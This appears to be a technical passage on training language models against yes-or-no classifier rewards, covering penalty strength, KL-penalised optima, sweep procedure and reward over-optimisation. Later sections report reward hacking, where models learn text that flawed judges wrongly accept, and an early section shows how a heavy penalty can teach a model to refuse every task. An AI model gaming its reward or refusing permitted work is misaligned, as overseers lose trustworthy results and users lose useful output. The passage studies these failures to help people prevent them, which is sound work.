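Sign errors happen in this kind of training, and the output may not look broken. Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to continue book passages in a positive, happy tone. While reorganising their code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write the text that the reward model scored lowest.

A reversed reward would usually have led to gibberish, which is easy to spot. But the bug also changed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model still stayed close to natural language. This sounds odd, because a KL penalty with the wrong sign should drive the model away from the base model. The account makes sense if one reversal hit the reward and the penalty together and another then restored the penalty. In the notation used earlier, with $r$ for the reward model's score, training would have maximised

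$$-r(s) - \tau \log \frac{\pi(s \mid x)}{\pi_0(s \mid x)}$$

instead of the same expression with $+r(s)$.

The instructions to the human raters determined what the worst possible text was. Raters were told to treat sexually explicit or offensive continuations as strongly negative, even if the tone was cheerful. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem after the run had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) calls the output "maximally bad" and suggests a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the assembly line. The raters were reading samples during training, so with a similar mechanism one of them could have stopped the run.

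Fluent text is therefore no evidence that the signs are right. The same goes for XFBoost's steady grammar scores, since a model can describe cap sleeves that don't exist in perfect English. A short test is more reliable:

1. Give the classifier a text that people clearly accept and one that they clearly reject. Check that the values reaching the loss are 1 and 0. This would catch labels that follow the convention in XFBoost's data.
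2. Sample one text from the model and record its log-probability. Set its label to 1 by hand, switch off the KL penalty and take one small step of plain gradient descent. The log-probability of that text must rise.
3. Restore the original weights, set the label of the same text to 0 and take the step again. With a penalty for rejection, the log-probability must fall.
4. To test the KL penalty, start from a model that has already moved away from the base model, and give every text the same reward. Subtract that reward as the baseline, so that only the KL penalty affects the weights. After a few steps, the divergence must be smaller.

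Steps 2 and 3 should use the same random settings before and after the update, because noise can otherwise hide a small change. The printed loss fails step 3 if its targets are the sampled words, because the rejected text becomes more likely. The test takes a few minutes and needs no human labels beyond those for the two texts in step 1. It should run after every code change, because the bug at OpenAI came from a routine reorganisation of the code.

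## Choosing the strength of the punishment

With the corrected loss, an accepted sentence earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one a reward of $-\rho$. A larger $\rho$ looks as if it should make the model more careful, but on average it doesn't. The expected reward is

$$p - \rho\,(1-p) = (1+\rho)\,p - \rho$$

and its gradient is exactly $(1+\rho)\nabla p$. Raising $\rho$ from 1 to 10 makes the average step 5.5 times as long and leaves its direction alone, which is also what a higher learning rate does. Adam, the optimiser most developers use, even undoes much of the change in length, because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient.

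This result assumes a large number of fresh samples from the current model, a loss with no other terms, and only two possible rewards. Training runs usually break at least one of these conditions, and then $\rho$ does matter.

### The penalty as a baseline

The rewards of 1 and $-\rho$ can be rewritten as

$$(1+\rho)\,\big(C(s) - b\big), \qquad b = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}$$

so choosing $\rho$ amounts to choosing a baseline. With $\rho = 0$ the baseline is 0, with $\rho = 1$ it is 0.5 and with $\rho = 9$ it is 0.9. Like any baseline, it changes how noisy the steps are. The usual default, $b = p$, corresponds to $\rho = p/(1-p)$, which is 1.5 at an acceptance rate of 60% and 19 at 95%. A fixed $\rho$ therefore goes out of date as training raises $p$, and it can't suit easy and hard prompts at once.

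At $b = p$, the upward and downward pushes also balance, because subtracting the mean from yes-or-no rewards gives the accepted and rejected samples equal and opposite total weights (*Don't Let Gains FADE*, 2026). If the classifier accepts three of four descriptions, each accepted one has a weight of 1/4 and the rejected one has a weight of −3/4.

Once a program subtracts the mean reward, $\rho$ only scales the step. If the program also divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, $\rho$ cancels completely. Those four descriptions get advantages of 0.58 and −1.73 whether $\rho$ is 1 or 100. A developer who wants to change the balance has to multiply the advantages *after* normalising them, say by $w_+$ for accepted text and $w_-$ for rejected text. For large groups, the average step on one prompt is then

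$$\left[\,w_+\sqrt{\tfrac{1-p}{p}} + w_-\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{1-p}}\;\right]\nabla p$$

This still points along $\nabla p$, but the weights now determine how much each prompt counts. With $w_+ = w_- = 1$, a prompt with a 95% acceptance rate counts as much as one with a 5% rate. With $w_+ = 0.2$ and $w_- = 1$, the 95% prompt counts four times as much as the 5% one. Extra punishment applied this way shifts training towards prompts the model already handles well, which is probably not what most people expect.

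Generating text is slow, so programs often take several training steps on one batch, or train on text from a slightly older copy of the model. The effect of the baseline $b$ on the gradient then no longer averages to zero. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) points out that lowering $b$ by 0.1 adds 0.1 times the gradient of ordinary imitation training on the older copy's text. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) gives an intuitive reason to push less hard against failures in this setting, which is that mistakes a different model made are not particularly worth learning from.

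Lowering the baseline has had mixed results. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compares GRPO with a method that lowers the baseline, both trained on old samples. The lower baseline raised the average score over seven mathematics tests from 46.4 to 48.4. Scores rose 9 points on MATH500 but fell on all three sets of AMC and AIME contest problems. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) removes the punishment entirely, giving rejected samples no weight and accepted ones a weight of $1/p$. This trains the model to match the older copy's output after filtering.

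### The optimum under a KL penalty

Other terms in the loss also give $\rho$ a real effect, because it sets how much the classifier's verdicts count against them. For a KL penalty of weight $\tau$, the effect has an exact formula. Let $R(s)$ be the reward, and define

$$\pi^*(s \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(s \mid x)\,e^{R(s)/\tau}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

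$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}[R(s)] - \tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \tau \log Z - \tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It multiplies the base model's probability of every accepted sentence by $e^{1/\tau}/Z$ and that of every rejected sentence by $e^{-\rho/\tau}/Z$. If $p_0$ is the base model's acceptance rate and $p^*$ the optimum's, then

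$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{(1+\rho)/\tau}\;\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

The optimum depends on $\rho$ and $\tau$ only through the ratio $(1+\rho)/\tau$. For example, $\rho = 1$ and $\tau = 1$ give the same optimum as $\rho = 3$ and $\tau = 2$, so there is no need to tune both.

Suppose the classifier rejects 26.6% of the base model's sentences, the same share of GPT-2's science-fiction sentences that human raters rejected in a study by Peng and colleagues.

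| $(1+\rho)/\tau$ | Share rejected at the optimum | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.6% | 0 |
| 1 | 11.8% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 4.7% | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.7% | 0.28 |
| no upper limit | 0% | 0.31 |

The last row is the filter's distribution, $\pi_{\mathrm{acc}}$, which the optimum approaches as the ratio grows. Hard prompts need a larger ratio to get close to it. At a ratio of 4, a prompt whose acceptance rate starts at 5% reaches only 74%.

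The classifier used by Peng and colleagues rejected 35.1% of the science-fiction sentences before fine-tuning and 15.8% after it. They used no KL penalty, but a penalty would give the same change if the gap between the two rewards, divided by $\tau$, were about 1.1. In practice this ratio is often much larger. Zhu and colleagues used a $\tau$ of 0.001 for PPO and GRPO, which with rewards of 1 and −1 would give a ratio of 2,000 before any normalising of the rewards. The optimum is then practically identical to the filter's distribution, and how close the model gets to it depends on the number of training steps.

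### When the model can refuse

So far every text has earned either 1 or $-\rho$. Suppose the shop also allows the model to write "no description available" and gives that text a reward of 0. If a real description has a probability $q$ of being acceptable, its expected reward is $q - \rho(1-q)$, which is positive only when

$$q > \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}$$

The threshold is 50% at $\rho = 1$, 80% at $\rho = 4$ and 90% at $\rho = 9$. It equals the filter's threshold when letting a bad text through is considered $\rho$ times as bad as losing a good one.

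In the shop, half of the products have an acceptance rate of 95% and the other half 25%. With $\rho = 1$, the model gets the highest expected reward by describing the first half and refusing the second. With $\rho = 30$, the threshold is about 97%, so the model does best by refusing every product, even though it gets half of them right 95% of the time.

An accepted description gets a reward of 1 at any $\rho$, so refusing is better only where the model can't raise its chance of acceptance by writing a better description. But early in training, that chance is low on many prompts. A large penalty could teach the model to refuse before it has learned to write better descriptions, and a model that always refuses produces no descriptions to learn from. Starting with a small $\rho$ and raising it later should reduce this risk.

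The reward for refusing matters more than the size of the penalty. If the classifier labels refusals as acceptable, refusing earns the full reward for every $\rho$. Bland text such as "a dress in a floral print" also earns 1 for every $\rho$, so lowering the penalty won't make the descriptions livelier.

### Training on rejected answers alone

The one-sided training by Zhu and colleagues tests the two extremes of this balance, since one version of the model learned only from right answers and another only from wrong ones. The model wrote eight answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems from the MATH collection, and a program marked them right or wrong. A third version learned from both kinds of answer, with the right ones weighted at 0.1. *AGPO* (2026) describes this as a reward of +0.1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, which is equivalent to $\rho = 10$ except for the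 step size.

They then drew 256 answers to each test problem and reported Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 counts problems the model solves even once in 256 attempts, so it falls if the model loses approaches that sometimes worked. The table gives both as percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 | AMC23, Pass@1 | AMC23, Pass@256 |
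|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Accepted only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Rejected only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both, accepted weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

On MATH, accepted-only training raised single-try accuracy by 11 points but lowered Pass@256 by almost 6. With four attempts, the model trained this way already scored below the untrained model, 81.6% to 83.7%. Rejected-only training raised single-try accuracy by 12.5 points without lowering Pass@256. The contest results are less reliable. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3% and 56.7% is one problem.

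The comparison with PPO and GRPO is also slightly confounded, because those two runs used a KL penalty and normalised rewards. The one-sided runs had no KL penalty, and their rewards weren't normalised because normalising a batch of identical rewards would turn them all into zeros. The comparison between accepted-only and rejected-only training is fairer because both used the same settings.

Why do those two differ at all, if both have $\nabla p$ as their average gradient? A small example shows the reason. Suppose a model has two good answers, each with a probability of 0.25, and one bad answer with a probability of 0.5. Take one step of size 1 on a single sample:

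| | Good answer A | Good answer B | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| After rewarding A | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| After penalising the bad answer | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Both steps raise the acceptance rate to about 70%. The penalty treats A and B alike, but rewarding A makes it 2.7 times as likely as B, though B is just as good. The next accepted sample will probably be A again, which widens the gap. If the program had drawn B first, B would have pulled ahead, so the effect averages out over many runs, but each run still drifts towards whichever good answer it happened to sample.

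Accepted-only training keeps changing the model even after it has stopped making mistakes, because it still reinforces every correct sample, while rejected-only training stops changing the model at that point. In line with this, Zhu and colleagues found that the model's word choices quickly became less random with accepted-only training but stayed about as random as the untrained model's with rejected-only training.

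Earlier theory on baselines describes the same effect. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compares baselines equally far above and below the one that minimizes gradient noise, which give equally noisy gradients. The lower baseline makes a policy commit to actions it has already tried, while the higher one makes it more likely to try others. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) notes that a baseline may help more by reducing this commitment than by reducing noise. Accepted-only training has a baseline of 0 and rejected-only training a baseline of 1, the two ends of the range.

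### What later studies found

The result depends on the model already having good answers, because penalties only move probability to its other likely answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest their weighting for models with strong prior ability, such as the Qwen models. Their other model, Qwen3-4B, had strong ability before any of this training. Its reasoning mode scored 94.5% on MATH without it, about as high as its ordinary mode scored after rejected-only training. They also report that accuracy declines noticeably after hundreds of steps of rejected-only training, but not when accepted answers get a small weight.

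Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the one-sided training on three models and found it less effective. On a mathematics model much like the one above, training on only accepted or only rejected answers improved the training reward, but less than training on both. A model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 got worse with either kind alone. The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, learned to guess the result without working it out when trained only on accepted answers, while training only on rejected answers produced no steady progress and eventually garbled characters.

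Tang and colleagues then multiplied the advantages of either the accepted or the rejected answers by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 on the mathematics model. The ratio between the two weights mattered much more than their absolute size, as expected if the overall scale only changes the step size. The model did best on held-out problems when accepted answers had half the weight of rejected ones. Too much weight on rejected answers slowed learning.

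These rewards all came from programs that check answers. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAPO*, worked on open-ended medical questions, whose answers no program can check. Their graded reward combined a format check, word overlap with a reference answer, similarity in meaning and a language model's judgement. An answer counted as accepted if its reward was at least the average reward of the four answers to the same question. They tried weights from 0.05 to 5 for both accepted and rejected answers.

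On RJUA, a set of urology questions, the best ratio of accepted to rejected weight was about 1 to 5. It raised the word-overlap score from 0.301 with equal weights to 0.335 or 0.337, depending on which weight was scaled. The scores are noisy, so this gain is not solid support for punishing harder. Two other runs, both with a 5-to-1 ratio, scored 0.274 and 0.302, a gap almost as large as the gain. On CMD, a second set of medical questions, the 1-to-5 ratio had no clear advantage.

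The comparison of ratios also leaves out the scores from the language model judge, which were lower with penalties. On CMD, answers from the rejected-only model scored 0.544, compared with 0.649 for equal weights and 0.783 for accepted-only training. The penalties seem to have brought the text closer to the reference answers but lowered the judge's scores. With the heaviest penalty, a weight of 5, the reward reached the highest level during training but fluctuated strongly towards the end.

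The preferred settings correspond roughly to a $\rho$ of 2, 5 and 10, though two of the three studies applied the weights after normalising. Xiong and colleagues, whose results appeared earlier, found that accepted-only training with clipping beat equal rewards and penalties. So the evidence favours giving some weight to both accepted and rejected text, and perhaps more to rejected text when variety matters, but it doesn't single out a value. None of these studies used a yes-or-no classifier trained on human judgements. Such a classifier sometimes rejects good text, and a heavy penalty then lowers that text's probability as strongly as it would for bad text.

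### How strong penalties go wrong

The loss on an accepted text, $-\log \pi(s \mid x)$, can't fall below zero. The loss on a rejected text, $\rho \log \pi(s \mid x)$, has no lower limit, so training can always reduce it further by making an already improbable text less probable. The gradient with respect to a word's logit is proportional to $1-\pi_w$, where $\pi_w$ is the word's probability, so it is strongest when that probability is close to zero.

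Most of the probability that a penalty removes goes to the output the model already considered likeliest, as Ren and Sutherland showed in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024). They call this the squeezing effect, and it is worst when the penalised text was unlikely to begin with. Suppose four words have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and a program penalises the last one three times with a step size of 1:

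| | First word | Second word | Third word | Penalised word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After one step | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| After three steps | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The penalty did not target the second and third words, but it reduced their probabilities to nearly zero. If the third word was the right one, the penalty has made the model worse.

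Ren and Sutherland measured the effect in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on stored pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Over eight passes through the data, the probability of almost every answer they tracked fell, while the log-probability of the model's most likely words rose from −113 to −63. Those words don't necessarily form a good answer, and the researchers suggest that their rising probability could explain why some models start repeating phrases.

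One remedy was to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO. This made the rejected answers less improbable, so the penalties did less damage. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers won 69% of comparisons with the ordinary procedure when ChatGPT was the judge, and 60% when Claude was.

Fresh samples give a good deal of protection, because a program that samples from the current model would draw the fourth word only once in a hundred tries, and less often after each penalty. With stored samples, the program keeps penalising the word however rare it has become, which is a reason to be careful with $\rho$ when reusing a large batch.

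It also means the squeezing effect may not explain what penalties do in PPO or GRPO. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, checked at several points in training whether the penalties were moving the model towards the answers it eventually gave. In PPO and GRPO, the penalties mostly worked against the rewards and didn't pull the model towards any stable target. The researchers think this helps keep the model exploring, and they got better results by changing the strength of the penalties during training.

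Several methods weaken the penalty on text that the model is already unlikely to produce. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reduces the gradient only for such text, on the grounds that penalties are useful until the text becomes that unlikely. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) lists three alternatives to the raw log-probability. The simplest is the unlikelihood loss, which is $-\log(1-\pi_w)$ for a word with probability $\pi_w$. It can't fall below zero, and its gradient with respect to the word's logit is $\pi_w$ instead of $1-\pi_w$, so a word with a probability of 0.01 gets a gradient of 0.01 instead of 0.99.

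But the unlikelihood loss has the opposite weakness. It most strongly penalizes words to which the model assigns high probability, such as "the", so the model may unlearn ordinary grammar. This makes the loss a poor match for a classifier that judges whole sentences.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) looks at the whole text and compares its probability with the base model's. (A variant called SimNPO uses the average log-probability per word and makes no such comparison.) The gradient of NPO is the ordinary penalty multiplied by

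$$\frac{2\,\pi(s \mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi(s \mid x)^{\beta} + \pi_0(s \mid x)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that controls how fast the penalty fades. The factor is 1 at the start of training. With $\beta = 1$, it is 0.18 once the text has become a tenth as likely as it was. Common words keep their protection, because the factor applies equally to every word. Feng and colleagues reach a similar result from another direction, since their penalty is close to zero for wrong answers in which the model has little confidence.

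### Finding a value

The original papers offer no starting point. Peng and colleagues call $\rho$ a hyper-parameter, meaning a setting that the developer picks, and Peng and Sollami say only that it is a constant of at least 1. Neither paper gives the value used or compares several. A value would be hard to reuse anyway, given the doubts about the sign of the printed loss and, in the earlier paper, a decay factor that weakens the penalty during training. A developer therefore has to run a sweep, which means training the same model with several values and comparing the results:

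1. Check that $\rho$ reaches the weights. Run one step from the same starting point and the same batch with $\rho = 1$ and $\rho = 10$, using plain gradient descent. If the updates are identical, the program is normalising $\rho$ away, and the weights have to come after the normalisation.
2. Divide both rewards by $1+\rho$, so that accepted text earns $1/(1+\rho)$ and rejected text $-\rho/(1+\rho)$. The average step then has the same length for every $\rho$, and so does the optimum under a given KL penalty. Without this, a larger $\rho$ may win merely because it trains faster.
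3. Set $\tau$ separately. With the rescaled rewards, the odds of acceptance at the optimum rise by a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$. To get from 26.6% rejected to 1%, $1/\tau$ has to be about 3.6.
4. Try $\rho$ = 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10, with at least three random seeds each. Include a run that subtracts the measured acceptance rate for each prompt, since a fixed $\rho$ may not beat it.
5. Save the model at regular intervals. At each point, record the acceptance rate, the share of refusals, the average length and the variety of the output. Also track the log-probability of a fixed set of rejected texts. If it keeps plunging while the acceptance rate stands still, the penalty has stopped being useful.
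6. Use the classifier only to discard clearly bad settings. Have people judge new samples from the two or three best, without telling them which model wrote what. Telling 5% bad text from 8% takes about 1,000 judgements per model, because with 400 the difference is less than two standard errors.
7. If several values are equally good within the margin of error, take the smallest. Then test it once on prompts that played no part in the sweep.

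## Optimising too hard against the classifier

A sweep needs human judges at the end because the classifier's score can keep rising after the text has stopped improving. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the model has learned to exploit a particular weakness in the classifier.

The classifier gives a reward of 1 to every text it accepts, good or bad, so policy-gradient updates make both kinds more likely. As accepted bad texts become more common, the classifier's accuracy on the base model's samples becomes a less reliable guide to its accuracy on the current model's samples.

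Suppose the shop's model writes three kinds of description. The classifier accepts 90% of the correct ones, 10% of those that contradict the photograph, and all of those with an invented brand story, such as the homage to Thomas Burberry. People accept only the correct ones. Suppose also that the log-odds between any two kinds shift at a rate equal to the difference between their acceptance rates, which is a simplified picture of training. The shares then develop like this:

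| Training time | Correct | Contradicts photograph | Invented brand story | Acceptance rate $p$ | Classifier's accuracy on current text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 38% | 2% | 60% | 88% |
| 5 | 94% | 1% | 5% | 90% | 85% |
| 20 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 92% | 72% |
| 40 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 96% | 32% |

Early training helps a great deal because it removes the contradictions. After that, $p$ rises from 90% to 96% while the share of correct descriptions falls from 94% to 35%. The classifier would still be 88% accurate on the original samples. At the start, the brand stories caused only about a sixth of its errors, and their advantage over correct descriptions was 10 percentage points.

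In this simplified picture, the brand stories would gain nothing on correct descriptions if the classifier accepted every correct one. Real training can drift even then. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed a checker that accepts all good text and some bad. Let $h$ be the share of accepted text that people would reject. The share of good text is then $p(1-h)$, and it falls whenever

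$$p\,\frac{dh}{dt} > (1-h)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the loss from accepted text getting worse, and the right side is the gain from the checker accepting more text. $h$ can grow for two reasons. First, accepted errors contribute to the gradient in proportion to how common they are, so common errors tend to become more common. Second, because all texts depend on the same weights, an update that favours good text over rejected text may favour accepted errors even more.

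In a simulated task, correctness improved throughout when $h$ started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell from the start when it started at 50%. Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. They had prepared the model to produce correct answers as often as wrong answers that the checker accepted, so an ordinary model might not deteriorate this fast.

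### What a yes-or-no score prevents

A score with no upper limit can keep rising as text gets stranger than anything the raters saw, but a yes-or-no score gives such text at most 1, the same as a decent description. For a given prompt, this makes best-of-$n$ fairly safe, because extra drafts only bring its output closer to the filter's distribution, in which the accepted sentences keep their original proportions.

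Policy-gradient training has no such safeguard. Every mixture of accepted sentences earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't preserve the original proportions. A model that writes only brand stories still earns the maximum reward if the classifier accepts them all.

How much harm an error does also depends on whether the model can learn to trigger it. Random errors add noise and, once the program subtracts a baseline, multiply the useful part of the signal by $T - F$, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. That factor is 0.52 for the lenient classifier described earlier and 0.65 for the strict one. Random errors therefore mostly slow learning, although Gupta and Joshi note that wrong acceptances do more harm than wrong rejections even when the factor is the same.

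A learned classifier's errors are rarely random because they follow patterns in the text. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added faults to a perfect checker for arithmetic. When the checker accepted near misses, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 training steps and the model stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing a chosen word, the result depended on the word. One word did little harm to the model's reasoning, and accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained with the perfect checker. Another word was associated with a poor method of solving the problems, and according to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with the perfect checker. The model did not exploit a fault that worked only half of the time. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the checker's initial error rate is a poor guide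 to how training will turn out, because training collapsed in some runs where that rate had been very low.

### The founding measurement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how over-optimisation develops as a model moves away from its starting point. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights, which labelled 100,000 pairs of texts. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller models while tracking the gold model's score.

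The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss, and each formula has its own values for them. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several, which would normally be a reason for caution, but the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted to results for up to 1,000 drafts, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

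Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score fell more slowly. More labels also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing, and going over the same labels four times did not work as well as having four times as many. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but peaked at almost the same distance, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

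Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial model in KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal scores from the small reward model, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak gold score.

A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance. It made the model stop earlier on the same curve, much as ending the training sooner would have. It did raise the small reward model's score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

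A small divergence does not rule out over-optimisation either. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the reward of a legal-reasoning model rose between training steps 15 and 45 while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was still only 0.007. If that is an average per word, the divergence over a long answer would be much larger, but the logged value would not have alarmed a developer.

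The formulas don't apply to a yes-or-no classifier, because the share of acceptable text can't exceed 100%, and best-of-$n$ has a KL divergence of at most $-\ln p$, so its curve ends. A flawed score doesn't always produce a rise and fall, either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every text. It still ranks the texts perfectly, so picking the top scorer does no harm. The damage comes from errors that favour the texts the optimisation selects.

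### How far the labels allow the model to move

Gao and colleagues varied the number of labels but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

If $K$ is the smaller term, the model hasn't moved far enough to use the information in the labels. If $\log M$ is smaller, moving further gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm comes from a simple selection problem. When quality is normally distributed, the best of $m$ texts beats the average by about $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ standard deviations, so each further improvement in quality takes many more texts.

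Gao and colleagues treated the distance at which to stop optimising as something to measure for each reward model. Under the new formula, the KL budget should grow with $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of labels. Doubling the labels therefore justifies only about 0.7 more KL divergence, up to a constant factor.

The experiments support diminishing returns more strongly than they support the exact formula. A reward model with 70 billion weights supplied the gold scores, and the number of comparisons, $M$, ranged from 600 to 300,000. Over that 500-fold increase, $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40%. For the smallest proxy model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and $\sqrt{M}$, which would make extra labels far more valuable, explained 80.3%. When the labels had no noise, the advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer for the two larger proxies.

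Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ and a calculated version of the KL-penalised optimum, without training a policy or using human labels. Their larger datasets also covered more prompts, so it is unclear whether extra labels on the same prompts would follow the same curve. Their proof assumes normally distributed rewards, which doesn't fit yes-or-no verdicts. I still expect the broad advice that a few hundred more labels don't justify much more training to hold for a classifier.

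### The gap between the classifier and people

Peng and colleagues measured each of their seven models with both the classifier that guided the training and human raters. The table shows the percentage of sentences each marked as bad. The last column shows how far the classifier's figure moved relative to the human one.

| Text | Classifier, before | People, before | Classifier, after | People, after | Change in gap |
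|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCstories | 64.2 | 58.5 | 26.4 | 22.6 | −1.9 |
| Plotto | 81.3 | 72.9 | 59.2 | 53.1 | −2.2 |
| Science fiction | 35.1 | 26.6 | 15.8 | 18.3 | −11.0 |
| Comments, model first trained on toxic ones | 59.0 | 57.0 | 27.8 | 30.7 | −5.0 |
| Comments, balanced | 37.9 | 33.0 | 24.8 | 28.8 | −8.8 |
| Reviews, model first trained on negative ones | 71.1 | 76.3 | 45.4 | 42.3 | +8.3 |
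| Reviews, balanced | 44.3 | 36.1 | 35.1 | 29.9 | −3.1 |

Before training, the classifier marked more sentences as bad than people did on science fiction and in both runs on comments. After training, it marked fewer than people did. One of the runs on reviews showed the opposite change. The tests had only 50 to 300 sentences, so some of these reversals could be chance. The science-fiction shift is less likely to be chance, because it is about three standard errors if the classifier disagreed with people on 18% of the sentences both before and after training.

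If the classifier's error rates had stayed fixed, the gap should have risen in every run, because there was less bad text to miss and more good text to reject by mistake. It fell in six of the seven. The classifier's errors therefore seem to have shifted in the direction that training rewards. The figures don't show whether the models wrote more bad sentences that the classifier accepts or fewer good ones that it rejects.

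People also found less bad text after training in all seven runs, so this is at most an early stage of over-optimisation. But the classifier overestimated the progress. On science fiction, it recorded a fall of 19 percentage points, while people recorded a fall of 8.

### Exploited judges in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments trained models for longer against learned judges and found larger gaps. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, used language models to check mathematical answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Fine-tuning one of these judges raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62% and made it more reliable when it accepted an answer. But the fine-tuned judge was a worse source of reward than the original. The model trained against it learned to write patterns that the judge wrongly accepted, and its best average score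 was 55.6, compared with 57.3 with the original judge.

Judges that wrote out their reasoning were easy to fool with meaningless text, while judges that gave a verdict directly were much harder to fool. A training run against one of the direct judges showed no reward hacking. This is encouraging for a classifier like XFBoost's, which also gives its verdict directly, but the evidence comes from mathematics problems where the judges had a reference answer to compare against.

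Gupta and Joshi's survey includes worse outcomes. In one study with a yes-or-no judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into outputs with no content. In another, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The classifiers in XFBoost and its predecessor have published accuracies of 79% to 91% on generated text. The tasks are too different to use 81% as a threshold, but it is not clear that those classifiers were accurate enough for long training.

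*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tracked a judge model's errors during training. The judge answered yes-or-no questions about medical and scientific responses, and a panel of three stronger models checked its verdicts. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With a weak judge, the share of these that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

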